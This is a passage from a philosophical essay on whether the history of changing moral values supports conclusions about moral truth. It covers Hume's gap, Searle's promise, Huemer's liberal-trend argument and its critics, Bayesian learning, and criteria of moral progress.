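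No amount of polling would have supported the second step in the same way. Supporters of same-sex marriage will see the fall to 65% as a setback and opponents will see it as a recovery, even though both could have made the same forecast in 2022 and learned the same lesson from its failure.

### Why the logical gap is not the whole problem

Evidence often supports conclusions that it doesn't entail. A drug that has helped a thousand patients may fail to help the next one, but we still have good reason to prescribe it. A historian could therefore accept Russell's theorems and still hope that the record makes some criteria of progress more probable than others.

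Non-identifiability also threatens that hope. If the record is equally probable whichever criterion is correct, as in the earlier flat-likelihood argument, it doesn't change the probability of any criterion. This problem can also arise in non-moral questions. The clerk who always weighs two parcels together can't work out the weight of each, although both weights are physical facts.

In another respect, the logical gap is harder to escape. Russell's theorem holds whatever anyone believes, but the likelihood stops being flat once someone believes that societies tend to move toward what is better. In the earlier example, such a belief made someone 99.4% confident in the permissive criterion.

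That person has not refuted Hume. "Societies tend to move toward what is better" is a normative premise by Russell's test, since reversing the criterion for what is better would make it false without changing any facts. They also could not have learned it the way we learn that dark clouds bring rain. We have seen both the clouds and the rain, but to observe that past changes were usually improvements, we would already need a way to recognize improvements. This is a reason to think that Hume's point extends to probable inference, as it does on Qu's reading.

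### What Alice wants and what ought to happen

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem about inferring preferences as an instance of Hume's problem, with a person's behavior as the "is" and their reward function as the "ought". The comparison is right about the structure of the problem. If π is what Alice does, R is what she wants and p is the planner that leads from one to the other, then

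P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The sum covers every possible planner. Without P(p), the probability of each planner, we can't calculate how well any account of Alice's desires fits her behavior.

Suppose Alice calls in a poker hand she will probably win, and we think she is equally likely to want to win or to lose. Suppose also that her planner picks either the action most likely to get her what she wants or the action least likely to. If we give the first possibility a probability of 90%, her call raises the probability that she wants to win from 50% to 90%. If we give it 10%, her call lowers that probability to 10%. For a history of changing values, we would replace the planner with a mechanism by which a society's values respond to what is better, and the calculation would have the same form.

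But the missing premises are about different things. What Alice wants is a fact about her psychology. If we changed which worlds are ideal but left her mind as it is, "Alice wants to win" would still be true, so by Russell's test it is descriptive. A murderer's reward function may give a high value to his victim's death, but it doesn't follow that the victim ought to die. Because of Hume's gap, even an assistant that knew exactly what Alice wanted would need a further premise, that it ought to help her get it.

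Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that "rational" is an evaluative word too. When we call a choice a mistake, we usually mean the person should have chosen differently. That is a fair point, but the standard is one of good reasoning, not morality. We could also treat the planner simply as an account of how desires cause actions, and hope to learn more about it from brain science one day. It is much less clear what we could measure to find out whether one set of values is better than another.

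### Searle's promise

The most famous attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" uses the example of a promise to pay someone five dollars. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argues in five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has therefore promised to pay.
3. He has therefore placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. He is therefore under that obligation.
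5. He therefore ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to make each step valid, and argues that none of them is moral. Some are facts about the occasion, such as that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. Others are facts about English, or follow from the meanings of "promise" and "obligation". The last two steps also require other things to be equal, because Smith might release Jones from the promise, or a more urgent duty might override it. Searle thinks this condition need not involve a value judgment when nobody can offer a reason against paying. If it does, he would add "other things being equal" to the conclusion, which would still contain an "ought".

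Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, replied to Searle that the value judgment enters when we use the word "promise" without reservation. We can learn whom a religious community calls an infidel without accepting its view of how to treat infidels. In the same way, a detached observer could report that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Searle had anticipated this and answered that his argument is not a report of what anyone thinks. But Flew argues that only someone who accepts the institution of promising is entitled to make the argument in the form Searle intends. Sikora (1975) agrees with Searle that a promise creates at least some obligation, but denies that we can establish on purely factual grounds that someone has promised.

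Searle distinguishes questions within an institution from questions about it. "Ought Jones to keep his promise?" is a question within the institution of promising, while "Ought we to have promises at all?" is about the institution itself. His derivation doesn't try to answer the second question.

That limits what the derivation can contribute to a theory of moral progress. With an argument of much the same form as Searle's, one could conclude that a man enslaved in Mississippi in 1850 ought to have worked for his buyer, because the bill of sale made the buyer his owner under the rules of slavery, and an owner was entitled to his labor. We reject this conclusion because we think slavery gave nobody a genuine right to another person's labor. That is a judgment about the institution, and we need a judgment of that kind to decide whether abolition was progress.

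Flew thinks promising is essential to any tolerable human society. That may well be true, and historians could find evidence about what happens when promises break down. But "tolerable" already involves a judgment about which ways of living are acceptable, so using this claim to justify promising may assume part of what we want to prove.

### The Cornell realists

Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink, known as the Cornell realists, believe that moral facts are part of the natural world. They think we can support moral claims as we support scientific theories, by showing that they best explain what we observe, rather than by deducing them from nonmoral facts. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, mentions Brink's suggestion that the injustice of apartheid explains the protests against it and the instability of the regime.

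Gilbert Harman denied that moral facts help to explain what people believe, and he contrasted moral judgment with physics. When a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation is that a proton passed through, according to Pomona College's notes.

Sturgeon responded with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes set out. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining something, it would have happened even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon thought Hitler would not have done what he did if he had not been morally depraved, so Hitler's depravity is relevant to explaining his actions. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) applies the test to someone who sees children set fire to a cat and judges it wrong. On Sturgeon's view, the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. For it not to be wrong, the children would have to be doing something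 else, such as petting the cat, and then nobody would judge it wrong.

The linking premise is that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. Nearly everyone accepts it, but people with very different premises can pass the same test. A segregationist in 1958 might have said that interracial marriage was wrong because it mixed the races. He could argue that a marriage would have to not mix the races to avoid being wrong in this way, and that his neighbors wouldn't disapprove of it then. By his reasoning, the wrongness of interracial marriage helped explain why 96% of Americans did not approve of it.

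Sturgeon meant his test to answer Harman, not to show which moral claims are true, so he could fairly assume for the sake of argument that there are moral facts. The Cornell realists rely on whole theories to show which moral claims are true. Boyd, for example, holds that moral goodness is a cluster of human goods that psychological and social mechanisms tend to keep together. Historians and psychologists could test whether these goods support one another.

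But someone who ranks racial purity or obedience above those goods could accept all the results and still deny that goodness consists of the cluster. A realist might reply that physicists also need a background theory before they can take a vapor trail as evidence of a proton. This is true, and it isn't viciously circular to start with the moral beliefs we trust most and revise them as we learn more, but doing so still uses moral beliefs to interpret the record. Michael Huemer's argument from the long liberal trend also needs a link between history and moral truth.

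### Judging beliefs by how people form them

Sinhababu offers a link between is and ought that doesn't mention any particular moral view. He would identify the psychological processes that produce moral beliefs, measure how often each process produces true beliefs about nonmoral matters, and trust the moral beliefs it produces accordingly. Similarly, Galileo's contemporaries had checked the telescope only on distant objects on Earth, but they were right to trust it about Jupiter's moons.

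One of his examples concerns large numbers. People often place a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, though it belongs very close to the thousand. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same insensitivity to large numbers causes both results, we have a reason to distrust moral judgments about very large harms without assuming anything about the value of birds.

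Disagreement provides another measure, because when two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The record of changing values contains such contradictions. In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1958 and 94% in 2021. If we give the two polls equal weight and count everyone else as disapproving, 49% of the answers were approving. If a single process produced all the answers, it was right either 49% or 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

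The result would be more useful if approval and disapproval of interracial marriage came from different processes. Sinhababu notes that false beliefs about the mental abilities of women and ethnic minorities often rationalize a feeling that these groups are inferior. If psychologists found that the process behind disapproval also produced many false factual beliefs, while the process behind approval produced few, that would be evidence in favor of approval. A segregationist might agree to this method before seeing the results.

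The method still needs the premise that a process reliable about nonmoral matters is also reliable about moral ones. This premise is normative by Russell's test, because changing the moral standards could make most of a process's moral beliefs false without affecting the accuracy of its factual beliefs. Sinhababu admits that induction might fail when extended from nonmoral to moral matters, but thinks that people who bet against induction usually lose. Spacecraft eventually reached Jupiter and gave us an independent check on telescopes, but nobody has yet found an independent way to check a moral belief.

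## Is the steady direction of moral change evidence that it tracks moral truth?

The history of moral beliefs might contain indirect evidence that some of them are true, even if nobody can check a moral belief independently. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have moved in a liberal direction for centuries because liberal values are objectively correct and people have slowly come to recognize this. He uses "liberal" broadly, to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence.

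His opponents are skeptics who trace moral beliefs to emotion, culture and natural selection, none of which seems likely to lead people to objective moral facts. Huemer accepts that all three have a strong influence but thinks they cannot explain the trend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Over centuries, and in nearly every country, attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and other issues have moved in a liberal direction.
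2. These changes all fit a single coherent moral standpoint.
3. If liberal values are roughly correct, and people have some ability to recognize moral truth, we should expect a long-term movement of this kind.
4. Explanations that leave out moral truth can account for the movement only by accepting large coincidences.
5. So liberal values are probably correct, and people have been coming to recognize them.

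The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of the same history would undermine it.

### How moral truth could explain the trend

Huemer's evidence covers laws and conduct as well as opinion. Slavery was once widely accepted, and over about two hundred years every country made it illegal. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

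According to Huemer, some people in every society are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice some of its moral errors, though few get far ahead of their time. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the 17th century but would not extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so society moves a little closer to moral truth and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

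On this account, the injustice of slavery explains abolition by making it predictable, even if it doesn't directly cause anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to see it as unjust and abolish it.

Huemer rejects genetic explanations because values changed too fast. American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists had started having fewer children. He also denies that values drifted at random, because they changed in the same direction on so many issues and in so many places. He finds explanations of single reforms inadequate too. Industrial economies may have had less use for slaves, but that wouldn't explain why women's suffrage gained support and torture lost it in the same few centuries.

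### Wealth as a common cause

If a single cause affected many values at once, it would be no coincidence that they moved in the same direction, and the economist Robin Hanson proposes wealth as that cause. His *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, draws on statistical studies of how values differ between countries. One of the two main patterns in those differences correlates strongly with national wealth, and Hanson thinks it accounts for many of the attitudes on Huemer's list. Countries' scores on this pattern also rise as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth comes with an unusual jump in the score.

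Hanson infers that wealth changes values more than values create wealth, because things that correlate with wealth are usually effects of it more than causes. For example, countries have more televisions because they are rich, but televisions did little to make them rich.

Huemer considered the idea that people have genes that make them liberal when they are prosperous and secure. He objected that the aristocrats of the past were prosperous and secure, yet oppressed everyone else. If the genes responded to the wealth of the whole society instead, natural selection could not have produced them, because nearly all human societies were poor.

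Hanson replies that we can know wealth changes values without knowing how genes make this possible. He also gives examples of patterns within countries that differ from those between countries. For instance, rich people save more than their poorer neighbors, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. Illiberal aristocrats are therefore weak evidence against an effect of national wealth on values.

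But wealth and moral learning may both explain the change in values. People in rich countries know more astronomy because their countries can pay for telescopes and schools, and this is no reason to doubt the astronomy. If wealth gives people time to reflect, or brings them into contact with strangers they had learned to despise, it might improve their moral judgment too. Wealth undermines Huemer's argument only if it would have produced the new values even if they were wrong. Hanson suggests a process like this. He thinks that fear turned foragers into farmers, with farmers' values, and that wealth reduces the fear and lets people return to foragers' values.

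Wealth also can't be the whole explanation. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality in the World Values Survey rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Hanson would expect, but the gap in acceptance grew by half while their incomes stayed about equal.

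### Self-interest, empathy and imitation

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, proposes a different common cause, most people's dislike of being bullied, exploited or killed. He says nomadic foragers seem to have treated adult men within the group as equals and banded together against anyone who tried to dominate. Farming led to larger, hierarchical societies that conquered or absorbed the foragers. People in these societies still disliked oppression, but their rulers had armies, so liberal reforms came slowly, mostly when ordinary people gained power.

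As societies became safer, people grew more sensitive to violence and sympathized more easily with others. Crowds in medieval Europe watched criminals burn. Later generations accepted only hanging, then moved the hangings indoors, and many countries eventually abolished the death penalty.

Cofnas doubts that falling violence shows a change in moral beliefs. In one analysis of pre-Columbian remains, about 13.4% of hunter-gatherer skeletons showed violent injuries, compared with 2.7% of Inca, Aztec and Maya skeletons. He attributes the difference to states keeping the peace better, not to city dwellers discovering that murder was wrong. The American murder rate has likewise fallen by about half since the 1990s, though Americans didn't think murder was acceptable then.

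The order in which groups gained rights also seems to fit self-interest. White American colonists declared that all men were created equal but kept their slaves. An enslaved woman named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard similar words at a reading of the Massachusetts constitution in 1780, sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists applied human equality only to themselves if they had recognized it as a truth. Huemer could answer that they resembled Locke, who saw only part of the truth. Each account is therefore compatible with the colonists' inconsistency.

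Foreigners are a more useful case, because they have little power to press their claims on another country's voters. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters that Cofnas cites, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought it spent too little. We would expect this from self-interested voters. But concern for animals has grown in many countries even though animals can't campaign for themselves, so Cofnas has to rely on empathy to explain it.

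Some philosophers think that empathy is a way of perceiving moral truth. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread, so realists need to show why it should also be a guide to moral facts. He concludes that the liberal trend is no evidence for moral realism if realists and their opponents would both expect the trend, but he doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

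Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but draws a different conclusion. If moral facts are independent of what anyone wants, Cofnas has explained the trend without them, and a realist who insists that they also helped cause it is assuming what the trend was supposed to show. But some realists, following Thomas Hobbes, think that moral truths are truths about what rational self-interest requires. On that view, people who fought oppression for their own benefit were finding out what morality is. Whether the events count as moral learning or mere bargaining therefore depends on which theory of morality is assumed. Someone who thinks slavery would be wrong even if the enslaved could never resist will probably reject Arvan's theory, but the events don't rule it out.

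Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, raises another objection to the argument from coincidence, which is that the reforms Huemer treats as separate events influenced one another. Campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights both appealed to rights, and India's independence movement inspired others. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 had negotiated it together after a shared catastrophe. Reforms on nine issues in a hundred countries therefore provide far fewer than 900 independent pieces of evidence.

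Hopster also explains why the reforms fit together. People dislike being inconsistent, so once they grant a right to one group they find it hard to refuse it to a similar one. He admits that this dislike can also lead people to narrow the range of those whose interests they respect, so it produces a liberal trend only in combination with other causes.

The timing of moral change is also a problem for Huemer. Arguments against slavery are much older than its abolition. Hopster cites historical research by Pleasants, who found that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labor offered a workable alternative. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer, who believes in moral progress but not in objective moral facts, similarly asks why the shift came so late if reasoning caused it, since people have always been able to reason. He prefers a cultural explanation from Joseph Henrich,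 who argues that the medieval church's marriage rules broke up large kin groups and so made people more analytical and more cooperative with strangers.

### How far values have converged

Huemer expects societies to converge on liberal values the way scientists converge on a good theory. Hanson objects that history shows change, but not obviously convergence, which would require societies to differ less than they used to. The cross-national surveys described earlier support Hanson for recent decades, since national averages moved further apart on most values. Variation between countries in acceptance grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. Hanson concludes in *World Value Drift* (Overcoming Bias) that rich Western nations have changed a great deal and the rest of the world isn't following. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) found that a cultural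 divide grew even within Europe between 1990 and 2014, and that it was clearest in liberal values of this kind.

Widening gaps between societies' values are compatible with Huemer's argument. If some societies learn faster than others, the gaps will grow before the rest catch up, and he allows centuries for this. But narrowing gaps are compatible with his argument too, so neither pattern supports it much. His evidence is stronger on slavery, which every country has outlawed, than on sex and family life, where countries' values have recently diverged.

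How steady the trend looks also depends on the choice of examples and starting dates. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. Hopster accepts that there is a general trend but thinks selective examples and a Western perspective make it look stronger. If Cofnas is right about foragers, equality among men was normal for most of human existence until farming societies abandoned it. Over that longer period, such equality would have declined and then partly recovered instead of rising steadily.

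Sauer has a different reason for calling convergence a myth. He argues that people have always agreed on the fundamentals, citing a study by Oliver Curry and colleagues of historical and anthropological records from 60 societies. Of the recorded judgments about helping kin, returning favors, dividing resources fairly and other kinds of cooperation, 99.9% were positive. Sauer adds that experts and laypeople usually disagree about objective facts, as in physics, so such wide agreement is awkward for realists.

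However, most slaveholders would have agreed that cooperation was good but denied that it required them to free anyone. Huemer wants to explain a change in *whose* interests count. Sauer can treat disagreement about that as superficial, perhaps caused by false beliefs about the enslaved, but then he has to distinguish changed beliefs from changed values, which is difficult.

Sauer also points out that a thing can improve without becoming truer. Wheels roll more smoothly and last longer than they did in prehistory. If morality has a function, such as helping people cooperate, it might improve in the same way, with no moral facts to discover. But we can compare wheels because we agree on what they are for. A society with strict castes may cooperate efficiently, so anyone who thinks it is no better than a more equal one needs a standard besides efficient cooperation.

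### Can learning follow a predictable path?

Hanson has another objection, which concerns the steadiness of the trend. If people revise their beliefs rationally, he argues, their beliefs should follow a random walk. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, state the underlying rule as

E[Δb | b = p] = 0,

where b is someone's current degree of belief and Δb is the next change in it. The rule, called the martingale property, means that rational people can't foresee the direction of their own next revision. If I am 50% confident today and certain that good evidence will make me 70% confident tomorrow, I already have a reason to be 70% confident.

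Suppose a woman gives a moral claim a probability of 50% and then receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. The signal might be an argument, or the testimony of someone whom the practice in question has harmed. If it favors the claim, Bayes' rule raises her belief to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

If the evidence counts against the claim, her belief falls to 30%. Before she receives it, she thinks the two results are equally likely, so on average she expects to end up at 50%, where she started.

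An outsider who knows that the claim is true expects something else. The signal will favor the claim with a probability of 70%, so her expected belief is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. With more independent signals of the same quality, the outsider expects a steady rise:

| Signals received | Expected belief if the claim is true | Expected belief if it is false | Expected belief if nobody knows which |
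|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 50% |

If thousands of people received separate signals, their average belief would follow the second column closely. Rational learning can therefore produce a smooth trend, and Hanson's objection fails if he means that it never does. But only someone who already knows that the claim is true would know to expect the second column.

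The objection is stronger against people who can see the trend themselves. A man in 1900 might have noticed that opinion had been moving toward equality for a century, thought that people were learning, and expected them to continue. If he trusted his grandchildren to be better informed, he should have adopted the views he expected them to hold. If everyone had reasoned this way, opinion would have jumped ahead, and its later changes would have been unpredictable. Opinion instead kept changing gradually, so most people either didn't notice the trend, didn't regard it as learning, or didn't revise their beliefs rationally.

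Predictable changes can even be a sign of bad reasoning. He et al. tested language models on forecasts, reviews of scientific papers and value-laden questions. They found that the models' beliefs often moved further in the direction they already leaned, and that this was associated with lower accuracy on questions whose answers could be checked. A society whose members mostly hear their own side might become more liberal, or less, in the same way.

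Huemer's best reply is that new moral ideas take time to spread. Suppose that each year a convincing argument reaches 10% of the people who haven't yet heard it, and that everyone who hears it accepts it. After n years the share of believers is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten years and 88% after twenty. This share rises predictably even though each person changes their mind only once, when they hear an argument that is new to them.

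Hanson has a partial answer to this. He thinks that people who know roughly what others believe should learn from them. Someone who sees that everyone who hears the argument accepts it has a reason to accept its conclusion without hearing it. People often don't do this, because they distrust the converts or would lose friends by joining them. Huemer himself thinks it is hard to move far from the views of one's own society. So slow diffusion explains how a trend could be both predictable and a result of learning. But persuasive propaganda that reached 10% of the remaining population each year would produce the same curve.

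Knowing what new evidence people received would help show whether moral change tracks truth. In Overcoming Bias' *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, Hanson contrasts morality with statistics, where we can trace a new test to its inventor and watch its use spread. He thinks the moral arguments people cite today look much like old ones, and he suspects they mostly justify what people would have done anyway. Hopster points out that values shifted when formerly excluded groups joined the discussion. He counts this in favor of antirealism, but a realist could reply that the testimony of enslaved people was evidence slaveholders had lacked.

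### Is the argument circular?

Huemer warns against assuming that our moral beliefs are correct and then concluding that our culture is good at finding moral truth. He tries to avoid this by treating the correctness of liberal values as a hypothesis that the trend supports. His argument still needs two normative assumptions. The first is that people have some access to moral truth, so their errors tend to shrink over time. The second is that liberal values were a plausible candidate for the truth before we looked at the trend. He defends the second assumption by pointing out how well liberal values fit together.

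A calculation with invented numbers shows what these assumptions do. Suppose the trend has a probability of 80% if societies move toward moral truth and liberal values are correct, and also 80% if societies move away from moral truth and illiberal values are correct. The third possibility is that moral truth played no part. How likely the trend is in that case depends on how good explanations like Hanson's and Cofnas's are:

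| Hypothesis | Before considering the trend | After, if the rival explanations make the trend 10% likely | After, if they make it 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal values are correct, and societies move toward the truth | 40% | 71% | 40% |
| Illiberal values are correct, and societies move away from the truth | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Moral truth played no part | 50% | 11% | 50% |

The trend strongly supports the view that moral truth played some part if the rival explanations are poor, but doesn't support it if they are good. In both cases the first hypothesis remains four times as probable as the second, because the trend fits both hypotheses equally well.

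So Huemer needs a separate reason to think that societies move toward moral truth. He argues that liberal beliefs look like the result of overcoming bias, since evolution and culture would lead us to favor our own group and admire conquest. But an evolutionary explanation of a belief doesn't show that it is false, and empathy has an evolutionary explanation too. Huemer's examples of apparent biases also include the idea that one's own children matter more than other people, which many liberals accept. We can call loyalty to one's own group a bias, and concern for strangers a correction of it, only if we already assume that strangers matter equally.

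Huemer compares our belief that slavery is wrong with our belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Few of us could calculate the Earth's age, but we trust the scientists who did. He thinks we can trust our culture about slavery because it also reached its view by a reliable process. Scientists, however, can test their methods against predictions that don't depend on the Earth's age. Huemer supports the reliability of moral reformers partly by comparing moral reasoning with mathematics, where people gain knowledge by reasoning alone. That comparison doesn't presuppose liberal values, but it doesn't show that the reformers who won were the ones who reasoned well.

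Huemer's argument depends on prior assumptions, but it need not be circular. Someone who already believes that human moral judgment is somewhat better than chance, and who finds the rival explanations weak, can reasonably become more confident in liberal values because of their history. The argument becomes circular when its defenders use it against someone who believes in natural hierarchy, and their only evidence that the reformers were less biased is that the reformers rejected hierarchy.

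## How much is settled by agreeing that some changes were progress?

Few people today would defend slavery or take the vote away from women, though a believer in natural hierarchy may deny that the liberal trend points toward moral truth. Most of us are surer that abolition and women's suffrage were improvements than we are of any moral theory. A common reply to such a denial is therefore to start from these cases and look for a criterion of progress that fits them. This adds moral premises to the record, but nearly every reader already accepts them.

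In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) notes that philosophers' favorite example of moral progress is the abolition of chattel slavery in Britain and the United States. Many use it as a benchmark, so if a definition of progress fails to cover abolition, they revise the definition rather than question whether abolition was progress.

If abolition was progress, a criterion G and its opposite, −G, can't both be correct. A single verdict like this rules out criteria that no amount of polling could. The criteria that remain form the identified set, and further verdicts can shrink it.

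### What two agreed steps leave open

Suppose we score a society from −1 to 1 on two values: a, concern for strangers, and b, loyalty to one's own community. The society moves from (0, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3), so its people come to care more about strangers and less about their own community. Assume the criterion is a weighted sum and both values are good, so both weights are positive. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so let r be the weight on b divided by the weight on a.

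In the first step, a rises by 0.4 and b falls by 0.2. This is progress if 0.4 − 0.2r is greater than zero, which means that r must be less than 2. The second step is a harder bargain, and if the steps keep changing in the same way, the next will take the society to (0.9, −0.1):

| Step | Change in a | Change in b | Progress if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.4 | −0.2 | r is less than 2 |
| Second | +0.3 | −0.3 | r is less than 1 |
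| Next | +0.2 | −0.4 | r is less than 0.5 |

People who call both past steps progress can have any r between 0 and 1. They can therefore agree about the society's whole history but disagree about its next step, which someone with an r of 0.3 will see as a gain of 0.08 and someone with an r of 0.8 will see as a loss of 0.12.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), describe a real dispute of this kind. Liberal cosmopolitans and liberal nationalists both believe all people have equal moral worth but disagree about what follows from it. Buchanan and Powell warn that growing concern for outsiders could weaken people's commitments to their own group too much. They choose examples that both camps regard as progress, so those examples can't settle the dispute.

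A definition of moral progress could decide whether the next step is progress. According to *Morality's Progress* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dale Jamieson defines moral progress as the increasing dominance of impersonal reasons for action over personal ones. The next step probably fits that definition, but a nationalist would see this as a reason to reject the definition.

The second verdict also makes the first one redundant, because any r below 1 is below 2. A long list of agreed cases may therefore narrow the criteria no more than a single difficult one. If concern for strangers had risen and loyalty had not fallen, the change would have been progress under any positive weights, so calling it progress would have ruled none of them out. People agree most readily about changes like that, so the least controversial cases tend to narrow the weights the least.

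Verdicts of progress in this example also can't rule out a criterion that gives loyalty almost no weight. We would need an agreed case of regress to do that. If everyone thought it would be a change for the worse to gain 0.1 in concern for strangers and lose 0.4 in loyalty, then r, the weight of loyalty relative to concern for strangers, would have to be more than 0.25. We could then invent cases that each halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow it to less than a thousandth of its width. But the later cases would be so finely balanced that few people would trust their answers.

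The assumption that both values are good also excluded many criteria. We can draw each weighting as an arrow from the center of a circle, with its direction showing the sign and relative size of the two weights. The two verdicts alone allow arrows across about 162 of the 360 degrees, including some that give both values negative weights. Requiring both weights to be positive reduces this to 45 degrees.

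Even so, two verdicts settle a good deal. For every r between 0 and 1, a change is progress if a rises by at least as much as b falls. The overall change from (0, 0.8) to (0.9, −0.1) meets that condition, since a rises by 0.9 and b falls by 0.9. So all the remaining criteria rank the society's final state above its first one, although they differ on whether the last step was progress.

Agreeing that some changes were progress gives us a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of states and leaves others unranked. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, points out that a partial ordering can be enough to identify progress. We may know that A is better than B, and so that moving from B to A was progress, without knowing how C compares with either.

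### Better in one respect, or better overall

In the example, calling a step progress meant that the society had become better overall. Philosophers who start from agreed cases usually claim less. Buchanan and Powell list ten developments, including the reduction of slavery, equal rights for women, the spread of the rule of law and better treatment of some animals. They call these plausible instances of progress, other things being equal, and say this doesn't imply that the world as a whole has become better.

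Such a judgment establishes only that one weight is positive. Ten of them would rule out all but one of the 1,024 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, but any set of positive weights would still be possible. In the two-value example, agreeing that concern for strangers is good, other things being equal, would not have narrowed the range of r.

The weights matter when two items on the list conflict. Buchanan and Powell's list includes both greater freedom of expression and less racial discrimination. A law against racist speech might reduce discrimination but restrict expression. People who agree about all ten items can still disagree about that law.

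A correct weight may not always exist. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, imagine a Latin American government that moves a cultural group out of the Amazon rain forest to mine gold or drill for oil. The country gains welfare and loses a unique way of life. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom they quote, accepts that we can sometimes add up such gains and losses, but thinks no common scale exists in other cases. If he is right, part of the identified set would remain even if we knew every moral truth.

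### Grue and the simplest criterion

Agreeing on some cases doesn't determine how to judge new ones, and Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows that this difficulty also arises outside ethics. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes from "green" will expect emeralds first examined in 2050 or later to be green, but someone who generalizes from "grue" will expect them to be blue.

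A moral counterpart would be a criterion by which wider concern for others is an improvement until 2050 and a decline afterward. This criterion fits abolition and women's suffrage perfectly. The obvious reply, that we should prefer simple or natural criteria, is convincing against this example. It relies on the normative assumption that the date alone can't turn kindness into a vice, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

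Preferring simplicity is less helpful as a general rule, though. Goodman considered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue before 2050 and bleen afterward, and would think *our* word was the artificial one. Goodman's solution was to trust words, such as "green", that people have long used in successful predictions. Moral words such as "cruel" have a long history too, but later events can't confirm a moral verdict the way a new emerald confirms a prediction about its color.

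In the two-value example, the simplest choice is to weight concern for strangers and loyalty equally, but this makes the second step exactly neutral, so anyone who calls that step progress has to reject equal weights. The step after that is neutral if concern for strangers gets twice the weight of loyalty, progress if it gets three times the weight, and regress if it gets one and a half times. A ratio of 3 to 1 is perhaps slightly simpler than 3 to 2, but that is hardly a reason to think that loyalty matters less.

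The difficult choices are between criteria that all seem natural. "Nobody should own a human being" and "nobody should own a creature that can suffer" both condemn slavery, and neither mentions a date, but only the second also condemns owning farm animals that can suffer. Asking whether farming is like slavery doesn't settle the choice by itself. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which Jamieson cites, Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us little until we name the respect in which they are similar. Farming resembles slavery in involving ownership, and often suffering, but not in denying anyone the chance to live by their own plans. People who favor different criteria disagree about which of these respects matters.

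LSE's *Moral progress* criticises research for pointing to past changes that we now regard as obvious improvements while offering little help in finding future ones. Its author still expects the circle of moral concern to keep widening, to people across the globe, animals and future generations. That may be a good hope, but it extrapolates from one description of the past changes, that they widened the circle, rather than another.

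### Welfare as a stand-in for progress

Philosophers usually defend a standard of progress both by showing that it fits some cases and by giving reasons to care about what it measures. Welfare, moral inclusion and benefits that informed people would recognize are three serious candidates, and each can be made to fit the abolition of slavery.

Evans (2017), in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, doubts that philosophers will ever agree on what moral progress is. He proposes using a lasting rise in a population's average welfare as a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies moral progress. The measure would combine people's reports about their own lives with facts such as their health and education. He compares this with pain. Philosophers disagree about whether pain is anything more than brain activity, but both sides accept that certain brain activity reliably accompanies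 it, and both trust anesthetics.

Evans supports the proxy with evidence that happier nations have more trust, volunteering and support for democracy, and less corruption and racial intolerance. This shows that happiness and these traits tend to occur together, but it supports the proxy only for a reader who already thinks the traits make a society morally better.

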